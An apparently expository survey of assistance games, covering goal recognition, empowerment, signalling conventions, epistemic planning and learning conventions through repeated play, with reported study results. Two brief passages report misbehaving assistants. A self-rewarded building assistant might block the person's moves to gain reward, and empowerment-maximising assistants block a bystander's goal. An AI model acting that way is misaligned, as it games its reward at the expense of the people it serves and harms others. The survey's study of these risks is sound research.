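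The planner has to solve two problems for every possible goal, which can take too long for a robot that must help immediately. In one set of tests, a hidden agent rearranged lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner, the true word was always among those rated most likely, but each test took 20 to 35 minutes on the computers of the time. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but when it was given half of the actions, the true word was among those rated most likely in only 54 per cent of cases.

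All these tests assume that the observer only watches, but *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) point out that a real observer can move to get a better view, so it must plan which observations to collect. A helper can also change the situation it observes. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, consider a helper that unlocks doors in a maze for a person whose target it does not know. The helper learns little if it opens only one route, because she will take that route to almost any target, but if it opens several, her first turn may reveal where she is going. They show that a helper with enough influence over the maze can learn the goal efficiently, although their helper has many rounds to do so.

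### Recognising first or helping meanwhile

The simplest way to use goal recognition is to wait until one goal looks likely enough and then help with that goal. In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) argue that separating recognition from helping wastes information, because the helper ignores its remaining uncertainty once it has committed to a goal. Their method uses the helper's probabilities for all the possible goals at every step.

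In the running example, an actor wants to reach a red goal behind a blue door, while another possible goal, a green one, is behind a red door. Alone, the actor would need 17 steps to fetch the blue key, unlock the door and walk through. The helper initially considers the two goals equally likely. After the actor has taken a few steps towards the blue key, the helper is about 80 per cent confident that the actor wants the red goal. The helper then fetches the blue key and unlocks the door, and the actor changes course and reaches the goal after 11 steps.

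The algorithm treats picking up a key or unlocking a door as a *subtask*. It compares the cost of the actor's path so far with that of the best path to each subtask, and rates a subtask as more likely the less the actor's cost exceeds the best. It then works out which goals those subtasks would serve. The actor may change plans whenever a key or door changes state, so the helper then uses its current belief as the new prior and restarts the path comparison.

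To choose an action, the helper calculates how many steps each available subtask $c$ would save the actor under each goal $g$, written $\Delta_g(c)$, and picks the one with the largest average under its belief $b$:

$$c^*=\arg\max_c\sum_g b(g)\,\Delta_g(c).$$

Picking up a key saves no steps by itself, so the algorithm looks ahead to the door that the key will open. Suppose the helper thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the goal is red. Unlocking one door would save 6 steps if the goal is red and none if it is green, an expected saving of 3.6 steps. Unlocking another would save 4 steps in either case, so the helper does that first. A helper that had committed to the red goal would have started with the door that saves 6 steps.

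Shen and colleagues compared five helpers in simulated buildings with two to six possible goals. Actors without help took 40 steps on average.

| Helper | Average steps saved |
|---|---|
| takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 |
| commits to the likeliest goal after six observed actions | 9.9 |
| treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 |
| commits once its belief passes a threshold | 12.0 |
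| updates its belief and uses all of it | 13.7 |

The helper in the third row never tried to recognise the goal, but it achieved about three quarters of the best helper's savings by choosing subtasks that were useful on average across the possible goals. The gap between the two helpers narrowed when the actor sometimes moved at random. When the actor moved at random 30 per cent of the time, it took 91 steps alone, 60 with this helper and 58 with the best one.

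The advantage over committing early is also less general than the paper suggests. The threshold helper did slightly better when there were two goals (14.5 steps saved instead of 14.4) and when 40 per cent of the actor's moves were random. It was also a weak baseline, because it committed as soon as one goal was 5 percentage points more likely than an even split (55 per cent with two goals) and never reconsidered. A higher threshold might have done better.

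Even the best helper saved steps in only 65 per cent of the buildings. It could walk through walls, ignored how much it had to move, considered only the next useful subtask, and had no way to ask questions.

### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

These helpers list the possible goals and check each one, which works for six rooms, but a person might want to build too many different houses to check this way. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this larger problem in their Minecraft building game. A person and an assistant place and break blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10, using nine kinds of block as well as air. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain 1 point when either of them places or breaks a block that brings the building closer to the blueprint, and both lose 1 point when the change takes it further away. The blueprints come from houses that people had designed, and the researchers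 kept some for testing only.

They first fixed a model of how the person behaves, which made the assistant's problem a POMDP. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that tries out actions and makes the more rewarding ones more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses from a visible blueprint, but the assistant contributed nothing when the blueprint was hidden.

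Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. The assistant's score depended partly on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about a block sometimes lost a point. Placing a block is worthwhile only when the assistant is more than 50 per cent sure of it, and early in training it is almost never that sure. The clearest signal in the reward therefore favoured not building. But an assistant that stops building gets little feedback from which to learn when building is worthwhile.

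Extra training signals helped only slightly. One rewarded the assistant for the blocks it placed itself instead of the team's progress. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict and to act separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. In chess, the program knows the rules and what counts as winning. In the building game, the assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are right. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

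- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a probability for each kind of block at each position in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person could take next.

In each simulated step, the search picks an assistant action, draws a human action from the network's prediction and calculates the expected reward under the predicted blueprint. The assistant then favours the actions that the search explored most. In training, the program can compare the predictions with the true blueprint and the person's actual moves. This comparison gives a much clearer signal than the final score and is available even when the assistant does nothing.

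The network needs only about 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 positions, rather than a list of the 10<sup>400</sup> houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing any block because the reward adds up block by block.

The first test used a model of the person trained to imitate recorded players, and houses that had not appeared in training.

| Team | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
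|---|---|---|---|
| simulated person alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| with the basic PPO assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| with the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| with AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The results were just as good when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the network's first output, so the gain did not come from extra computation during play. But a version without memory, which saw only the current state of the building, contributed nothing, presumably because much of the evidence about the blueprint is in the order of the person's moves.

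How useful the assistants were also depended on the simulated people they trained with. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward finished 96 or 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. Assistants trained with them were the least useful to other simulated partners. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with search and finished 44 per cent in the same time. It learned to imitate people from recordings of only 18 games by five players.

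Sixteen people then built houses with the resulting assistant. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated the human player's helpfulness 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the imitator's 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, when it built the walls one block too high, a player could break one of the extra blocks and it would remove the rest.

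This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful long before it knows the whole goal. It can dig out a foundation while knowing little about the house, though it would need to know much more to decorate it. But the study was small, and the person had a blueprint on her screen that showed exactly what to build. In ordinary life, people often don't know exactly what they want.

### Goals in ordinary language

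A house in this game is always a grid of blocks, so the assistant knows in advance what form the goal will take. The goal behind a request such as "make breakfast the way I like it" has no fixed form. Recent systems represent the possible goals as sentences and use a language model to propose them.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person who partly controls it. The robot turns what it sees into a written description, lists a few likely goals for the scene, such as "pick up the sponge" or "open the oven", infers which one the person has in mind, and converts that goal into movements. The person's commands can override the help. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines what a person says with what she does, so her actions can clarify a vague description. The robot asks questions only when it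 needs to. Combining words and actions worked significantly better than using either alone.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the choice between asking and acting to this setting. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a few written guesses about what the user wants, weighted by how well each fits the conversation. It drafts several questions and, for each one, simulates the answer that each guess would lead to, updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks the best question only if the estimated value of that action, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering, is higher than the value of acting now. This is the calculation from the key example, with a language model supplying all the numbers.

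In simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 points. That lead seems to come from the example users in REVOIR's prompt. Without them, it only matched the assistant that always asked, though with an eleventh of the questions.

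In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, when users could sometimes correct a wrong answer. The other methods did not account for the information a correction would provide. In every test, though, the "user" was a language model. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one.

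### Widening the person's options

An assistant might avoid the whole problem by making it easier for the person to reach any goal. Researchers measure this with *empowerment*, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations that a person can bring about within a given time. Someone who can reach four rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. If the robot clears a corridor and she can reach eight, she has 3. The full definition also allows for chance:

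$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)} I(A;S_T\mid s),$$

where $A$ is the person's sequence of actions, $S_T$ is the state after $T$ steps, and $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much her actions determine where she ends up.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared this with goal inference on a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move.

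| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two options, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| infers the goal from two options, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence that it was wrong. Empowerment never led to this deadlock, but it took almost twice as long as inference with a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when the person got stuck would have moved the block away. Letting the person say "not there" would also have helped, but their assistants could not communicate.

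Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They reasoned that predictable code gives the programmer little control over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. The assistant then learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

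Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and another that had no such training but limited its suggestions to 20 tokens (word fragments). Fourteen preferred the empowering one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, while the other made 333. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted. More than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant were wrong or unwanted. The tasks were competition problems, which differ from most professional programming.

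The method depends on a prediction even though it does not name a goal. It writes the code that the programmer would probably write under most of the goals she might have, much as the helper that ignored the evidence opened doors that were useful on average. Other versions also need predictions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for example, requires a model of how people would behave under each possible goal, although the assistant does not need to know anyone's actual goal.

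Maximising a person's empowerment is the wrong objective when they want fewer options. If a man bricks up an old doorway and can then reach four rooms instead of eight, his empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2, so an assistant that maximises it would leave the doorway open. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of the approach. An assistant that tries to infer the man's goal could see him carrying bricks and help him block the doorway.

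The other weakness is that the assistant can disempower people it is not trying to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to a small grid and generated 400 layouts. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game.

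Assistants that inferred the user's goal did not avoid the problem and often did worse. The bystander lost empowerment in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts, with the highest figure for assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. When they trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander usually did about as well as with the random assistant, or better, but the user earned significantly less reward.

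## Agreeing on what actions mean

In the kitchen example, a tomato is evidence of soup because the sandwich contains no tomato. Many signals have no such connection to the goal, so agents using them can misunderstand each other completely even when they want the same outcome.

Suppose a carpenter needs a hammer half the time and a saw the other half. Her apprentice can't hear her over the noise of the site, so she raises either her left hand or her right, which are equally easy to raise, and he fetches one tool. Both score 1 if he brings the tool she needs and 0 if he doesn't. The table gives their average scores.

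| | He reads left as hammer, right as saw | He reads left as saw, right as hammer | He always brings the hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She raises left for hammer, right for saw | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| She raises left for saw, right for hammer | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| She always raises left | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two pairs that score 1 are *conventions*. In each, both people use the same mapping from goals to actions, and the other mapping would have worked as well. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such situations, now called *Lewis signalling games*, in his 1969 book *Convention*. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat these games as a special class of assistance games.

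A pair of policies is an *equilibrium* if neither agent can do better by changing policy alone. Both conventions are equilibria, and so is the pair in the bottom right corner, where she always raises her left hand and he always brings the hammer. The problem of determining which equilibrium the agents will end up in is called *equilibrium selection*. The shared reward gives them a reason to avoid the bottom-right pair, but not to prefer one convention to the other. Recursive reasoning about each other doesn't help either, because the two conventions are mirror images.

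If each of them picks a convention at random, they average ½, the same as if he ignored her hands. With five tools and five signals there are 120 conventions, and two people who pick at random agree on one tool in five on average, which is again no better than ignoring the signal.

Trial and error can also settle on a mediocre convention. Suppose she is equally likely to need a hammer, a saw or a chisel, and she can wave as well as raise either hand. She raises her left hand for either the hammer or the saw, and her right for the chisel. He answers the left hand with the hammer and anything else with the chisel. They succeed ⅔ of the time, and neither can improve on this alone, because no signal will get her a saw and he can't tell which of two tools the left hand means. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that research on how learning agents develop a language usually hasn't guaranteed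 that the agents reach the best equilibrium.

A designer who controls both agents can train them together. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) give an agent an extra reward when its action brings its partner's belief about the agent's private information closer to the truth than ever before. If the highest probability the partner has given the truth so far is 0.5 and the action raises it to 0.8, the extra reward is proportional to ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. The method produced strong pairs in the bidding stage of bridge, where partners may communicate only through their bids. But a pair trained this way has a private convention, and Tian and colleagues left open how well it would work between agents whose models of each other differ.

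### Planning from each agent's own view

Agents that have not trained together can sometimes coordinate by planning around what the others know. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives the example of a father who phones a post office employee and says he wants a present he is expecting, but doesn't ask where it is. The employee, who adopts his goal and knows that the present is at another branch, can work out that telling the father this will enable him to fetch it, and so tells him.

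*Epistemic planning* keeps track of what each agent knows as well as the state of the world. In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017), every agent reasons about the whole problem by itself and decides when to act. The agents coordinate only by observing one another's actions, including announcements, and never agree on a plan. To include a colleague's step in its own plan, an agent makes a *perspective shift*, working out what the colleague will know at that point and checking that this will be enough for the colleague to see that the step leads to the goal.

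Even if every agent has a plan that would work, the plans may not work together. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess piece on the middle square of a row of five. The team succeeds if the piece reaches either end. One agent can only move it left, and the other can only move it right.

*Lazy* agents prefer plans in which another agent acts. The left-mover waits for the right-mover to take the piece to the right end, while the right-mover waits for the left-mover to take it to the left end, so neither ever moves. *Eager* agents prefer plans in which they act themselves. They never reach this deadlock, but they can move the piece back and forth forever.

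*Optimally eager* agents consider only the shortest plans and, among those, prefer to act themselves. When the piece is in the middle, both ends are two moves away, so both agents try to act. Once the left-mover has moved the piece, the left end is one move away and the right end three, so the right-mover lets the left-mover finish. Bolander and colleagues prove that optimally eager agents always succeed if they all have the same information and each plans for every situation that could arise.

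If their information differs, the agents may disagree about which plan is shortest. Suppose the left-mover thinks the piece is on square 3 or 4, and the right-mover thinks it is on 2 or 3. In the worst case, the left-mover counts three moves to the left end and two to the right, so it waits for its partner. The right-mover counts three to the right end and two to the left, so it also waits. Bolander and colleagues fix this by having every agent count each move from the point of view of the agent who would make it. Both directions then take three moves, and eagerness breaks the tie in favour of acting.

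No such fix exists when each agent knows of a different target. If the left-mover knows only that the left end counts as success, and the right-mover only that the right end does, each knows of only one useful move. They undo each other's moves forever, whether they are eager or lazy. Bolander and colleagues conclude that any group of two or more agents planning in this way can fail on some solvable task. The agents could escape if they treated each other's moves as evidence, since a partner who keeps pushing the piece to the right presumably knows something about the right end.

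### When each agent knows only its own destination

In *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel, Bolander and colleagues (2019) obtain stronger guarantees for a narrower problem. Several robots stand on different cells of a map, and one robot at a time moves to an empty neighbouring cell. The shared goal is for every robot to reach its own destination. Each robot knows its own destination but has only a list of possible destinations for the others. A robot that has arrived can announce this, and then it is not allowed to move again.

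In a room of two by two cells, a square robot starts at the top left and wants to reach the bottom right, but the other robot thinks it might want the top right. The other robot is round. It starts at the top right and wants to reach the bottom left, but the square robot thinks it might want the top left. The square robot moves down, and the round robot moves left into the cell it vacated. The right-hand column is now empty, so the square robot can reach either of its possible destinations, and the round robot can finish afterwards in either case.

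Nebel and colleagues call such a position a *stepping stone*: one robot can reach all of its possible destinations without anyone moving aside, and wherever it goes, the others can still complete the task. They prove that a plan needs to branch on a robot's destination only at stepping stones, which keeps the length of the best plans polynomial in the size of the map. Uncertainty can still make the robots take longer routes. Bolander and colleagues describe a T-shaped corridor of four cells where two robots need seven moves, instead of the five that would be enough if both knew both destinations.

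Whether the robots arrive depends on how they replan after an unexpected move. A *conservative* robot keeps all the moves made so far as the start of its new plan and never plans to return to an earlier position.

| Type of robot | If everyone knows all destinations | If each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| lazy | may wait forever | may wait forever |
| eager | may go round in circles | may go round in circles |
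| optimally eager | always arrive | may go round in circles |
| conservative and eager | always arrive, but may take exponentially many moves | always arrive, but may take exponentially many moves |
| conservative and optimally eager | always arrive in polynomially many moves | always arrive in polynomially many moves |

These guarantees apply to maps where at least one robot can find a plan at the start. In the exponential case, nine conservative, eager robots that each need to take only one step could pass through all 512 possible arrangements before they stop.

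Optimally eager robots can fail because a robot knows its own destination and its colleagues don't, so they calculate different plan lengths. A move that shortens one robot's plan may lengthen another's, and the second robot may then reverse it. Conservatism removes this disagreement by requiring each robot to explain a colleague's first move as part of its own plan. To do that, the robot must plan from the colleague's point of view, setting aside its private knowledge of its destination. Once all the robots plan from the same information, their plans have the same length.

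Planning is computationally hard. Deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is NP-complete if every robot knows all the destinations, and PSPACE-complete if each knows only its own. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Nebel and colleagues take this difference as a measure of the value of discussing destinations first. For a fixed number of robots, however, planning time is polynomial in the size of the map, although the exponent grows quickly with the number of robots.

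These robots do not treat moves as evidence either. Nebel's *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty* gives an example where doing so helps. Two robots stand on the second and fourth cells of a five-cell corridor with a side bay in the middle. The first robot's destination is either the first cell or the fourth, and the other's is either the second or the fifth. No plan of the earlier kind works. But suppose the first robot moves into the side bay. If its destination were the first cell, it would have gone there and announced its arrival, so its destination must be the fourth. The other robot can now go to either of its possible destinations without blocking its partner.

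This signal works only if the other robot infers its meaning from the assumption that robots take the shortest route. That seems to require no convention, but Nebel concludes that all the agents have to reason at the same level, which they would have to agree on or learn.

### Joining a team of strangers

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners without any prior agreement. Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a challenge for AI in 2010. They proposed testing an agent by placing it in teams drawn from a pool of possible partners and comparing the teams' scores with their scores when another agent takes its place.

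One common approach is to keep a belief about the partner's policy and update it in the same way as a belief about the goal. Suppose our apprentice has found that 70 per cent of carpenters raise their left hand for a hammer and 30 per cent for a saw, and that all of them raise the wrong hand one time in ten. A new carpenter raises her left hand. He brings a hammer, but she wanted the saw. The probability that she uses the common convention falls to (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 21 per cent, so the next time she raises her left hand he should bring a saw. One mistake is enough here because he has only two conventions to consider. If she uses one that is not on his list, he may never work it out.

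Strangers also have to settle who does what. *Too Many Cooks* (2021), by Sarah Wu, Rose Wang and colleagues, introduced *Bayesian Delegation*, in which each agent keeps a belief about which part of the task every agent is working on. Suppose two cooks know the recipe, and one sees the other step towards the chopping board. If she would take that step 80 per cent of the time when she means to chop and 30 per cent when she means to fetch plates, his belief that she means to chop rises from 50 to 73 per cent, so he fetches the plates. If both reach for the knife, their next few moves will usually show who is doing what. The cooks in these experiments all knew the final goal, so the method deals with uncertainty about who is doing which part, while an assistance game deals with uncertainty about the goal itself. An assistant in an unfamiliar kitchen may face both kinds of uncertainty.

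### Learning a convention through repetition

Agents that will meet many times can learn what each other's actions mean. In the simplest case, one agent uses a fixed code and its partner learns it. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in the board game Gnomes at Night, in which a seeker and a helper take turns moving one piece through a maze. Only the seeker knows where the treasure is, and walls that stop one player may not stop the other. The players aren't allowed to talk, but a seeker who needs the helper to move the piece up might signal this by moving it up and down three times.

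The helper has to work out which of the seeker's moves are signals and which are just travel. It finds the shortest route through the squares the seeker visited, removes that route's moves from the sequence and treats the rest as the signal. While learning, the helper tries a response and the seeker answers yes or no. For each of its own possible moves, the helper builds a finite automaton, a small machine that recognises the signals the seeker uses to request that move.

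This helper raised the success rate by 62 per cent in 9-by-9 mazes and by 73 per cent in 12-by-12 mazes, compared with a helper that did not try to coordinate. It came within 4 and 8 per cent of a helper that received direct messages. But the seeker was a program that never changed its code, and the yes-or-no answers were themselves signals whose meaning both players knew from the start.

Agreeing on what actions mean is harder if both agents are learning. Suppose the carpenter and her apprentice use opposite conventions, and each responds to a failure by switching to the other convention. They will both switch every time and never match. If only one of them switches, they will match from the next round on.

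Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this observation into a theory. In each round of their repeated game, the person acts first, knowing her preference θ<sub>t</sub>, the assistant responds, and both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. To measure how well the pair learns over T rounds, they define *assistance regret*:

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_A^{t};\theta_t).$$

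The first sum is what the best fixed joint policy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the pair earned. The factor α is the fraction of the first sum against which the pair is measured. If the best policy would have earned 100 and the pair earned 80, the regret is 20 for α = 1 and −17 for α = 0.63.

A joint policy assigns one of $M_H$ human actions to each of $N$ preferences and one of $M_A$ responses to each human action, which gives

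$$M_H^{\,N}\cdot M_A^{\,M_H}$$

possibilities. The carpenter and apprentice have 16. Ten preferences and five actions for each agent give about 30 billion, too many to try one after another.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each human action selects one response, and a person who knows the menu will pick the best response for her current preference. Suppose the carpenter has two signals and six equally common jobs, and the apprentice can bring one of three toolboxes. Box A suits jobs 1 to 3, box B suits jobs 4 to 6, and box C suits jobs 2 to 5. The best menu contains A and B, which together cover all six jobs. An apprentice who builds the menu one box at a time would start with C, because it covers the most jobs, and adding either of the other boxes would bring the total to only five.

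The value of a menu is *submodular*, which means a new item adds less the more the menu already offers. Some efficient methods for such problems always achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapt one that also works when preferences change from round to round.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised algorithms would exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few complexity theorists believe. The proof uses a known result about choosing a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible, which is the same problem as choosing the toolboxes. This limit applies to the worst case among large games. In a game as small as the carpenter's, the agents can compare all 16 joint policies and find a perfect one.

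### Who should change, and how often

A good menu helps only if both agents know it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose an algorithm in which the person works out a policy for both agents and follows her half. She can do this because she sees her own preferences and can calculate what every other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant sees only the reward for what it did, so it learns by trial and error how to respond to each of her actions, keeping a separate record for each one.

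Every time she changes her policy, some of what the assistant has learned becomes wrong. The regret is therefore at most the sum of two main parts, the regret of her plan and the reward lost while the assistant catches up. She should change rarely, even if this means using a slightly outdated plan, and the assistant should adapt quickly. If her algorithm changes policy on the order of √T times over T rounds, total regret at the 63 per cent standard grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>, so the average regret per round halves with every sixteenfold increase in the number of rounds.

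Agents that agree on a code beforehand can do better than agents with no prior agreement. When the person wants to change policy, she plays a particular random sequence of actions, then uses further actions to specify the assistant's new policy. In a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions for each agent, the opening sequence takes 27 rounds and the new policy takes 2. The chance that the opening sequence ever comes up by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. With this code, regret grows roughly as √T, so playing four times as many rounds roughly halves the average loss per round. No algorithm can improve on that rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but it is not known whether agents can achieve it without the code.

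These results describe growth over many rounds, so they are of little use for short relationships. If the unspecified constant in the T<sup>3/4</sup> bound is set to 1, the bound for two actions each is larger than the number of rounds until about round 25 million, and so guarantees nothing before then. The algorithms may learn much faster in practice. People also probably wouldn't follow their half of the scheme, which requires a calculation over both agents' policies. The assistant's half is easier to use because it requires only a list of actions and the rewards the assistant has seen.

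The preferences may change in any pattern as long as they do not react to how the agents play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that with three tools and only two signals, whatever the agents do, they will get at least one of the tools right no more than half the time. If the carpenter's needs always shifted to that tool, the pair would average at most ½. But one of the three tools must have come up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed convention for the other two, chosen in hindsight, would have scored at least ⅔. The pair would therefore fall short of that convention by at least ⅙ per round on average, however long they played.

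That loss is measured against the best policy's full score. At the 63 per cent standard, the same argument rules out success only when there are five or more tools. The argument also assumes that needs shift in the most damaging way possible. A diner who tires of whatever the assistant has learned to cook well would be a milder case, and neither the guarantee nor the impossibility proof covers it.

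### Helping without learning the goal

The assistant in that game sees the reward, but *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a helper that sees only its partner's actions and never tries to infer the goal behind them. One motivating example is an exoskeleton that helps a person walk. The wearer adjusts her gait to save energy, but the device can't measure how much energy she uses.

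Let $x$ be her action, $u$ the helper's action and $f(x,u)$ the cost that she wants to minimise. Isa (2026) sets out the procedure in a poster on the work. In each period $k$, the helper commits to a simple rule for responding to her,

$$u=u_{k-1}+\nu_k L_k\,(x-x_{k-1}),$$

where $L_k$ is a direction chosen at random from a fixed set and $\nu_k$ sets how strongly the helper responds. She then adapts to the rule. She can always keep the previous pair of actions by staying where she is, so if she moves, it should be because the new pair costs her less.

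For example, suppose her cost is $(x-3)^2+(u-2)^2$ and both actions start at 0, for a cost of 13. If the helper never moved, she could get the cost no lower than 4. Instead, the helper first commits to $u=x$. She settles at $x=2.5$, which makes $u=2.5$ and lowers the cost to 0.5. The helper then reverses its response and commits to $u=5-x$. She moves to $x=3$, which makes $u=2$ and lowers the cost to 0, so they reach the best joint action even though the helper never calculates a cost.

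The proof requires three things of the cost and the helper's rules. The cost must be smooth. It must satisfy the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which means that its slope is steep wherever the cost is far above the minimum, so there are no flat places in which to get stuck. The directions that the helper tries must also fit the cost well enough to allow progress, an assumption called *subspace alignment*. The expected excess cost after $k$ periods is then at most

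$$\rho^k\,\bigl(f(z_0)-f^*\bigr)+\varepsilon_\infty,$$

where $z_0$ is the starting pair of actions, $f^*$ is the minimum cost and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, the first term falls to 11 per cent of its starting value after ten periods. The second term is 0 for a partner who adapts in a fully predictable way. For one whose behaviour is partly random, it is a level of error that further periods do not remove. A stronger response by the helper speeds up progress but raises that level.

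Isa and colleagues tested the method with 80 people, ten for each starting point. They also tested it in a simulation where the partner was a reinforcement learning agent and the two had to balance a pole on a cart. They report consistent convergence in both tests, with one-dimensional and multidimensional actions.

Here the helper stays fixed while the person adapts, the reverse of the repeated assistance game. Both methods prevent the two agents from continually changing in response to each other. The person, who can feel how well each combination suits her, does the searching, and the helper only decides which combinations are available to her.

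This approach loses some of the benefits an assistant gets from learning a goal. It needs a cost function that varies smoothly, so it doesn't suit discrete choices, such as between a hammer and a saw. The helper also learns a good joint action rather than an estimate of θ, so it has nothing to reuse if the person starts walking uphill.

The human evidence is also easier to interpret than everyday help would be. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) tested a closely related algorithm, in which the machine also had no access to the cost, and likewise found rapid convergence. The experimenters had told participants which cost to minimise, and the paper names this as a key limitation. With a person and a robot at work, nobody would know the cost function, so it would be hard to tell whether they had minimised it.

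## When each agent knows something the other does not

In most of the games so far, the person knows the goal and everything the assistant knows. But when a shopper uses an online assistant, she knows what she likes, while the assistant has read the reviews and knows which products tend to break, so neither can choose well alone.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, sets out a model for such pairs. A *partially observable assistance game* adds two items to the six that define the ordinary assistance game. Each agent has a set of possible observations, $\Omega^H$ for the person and $\Omega^R$ for the assistant, and a rule

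$$O(o^H, o^R \mid s', a^H, a^R)$$

gives the probability of each pair of observations once both have acted and the world has moved to state $s'$. The person still observes θ, and both still receive the same reward. But neither necessarily sees the whole state or what the other has observed, and each agent's policy can depend only on its own observations and actions. Because both actions appear in $O$, each agent can also change what the other sees. The shopping assistant, for example, decides which products appear on the screen.

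Planning is harder here than in the ordinary game, where the imaginary coordinator had to keep track of only one private item, θ, which never changes. The assistant now has private information too, and it may gain more at every step. Any two-agent Dec-POMDP is a partially observable assistance game in which θ has only one possible value, so finding an optimal joint policy is NEXP-hard in general.

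### The value of free information

A person who decides alone never loses by receiving free information, provided she uses it well. If $o$ is what she observes and $U(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, the information is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Bigr]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]\;\ge\;0.$$

The difference cannot be negative, because she can always ignore $o$ and do what she would have done without it.

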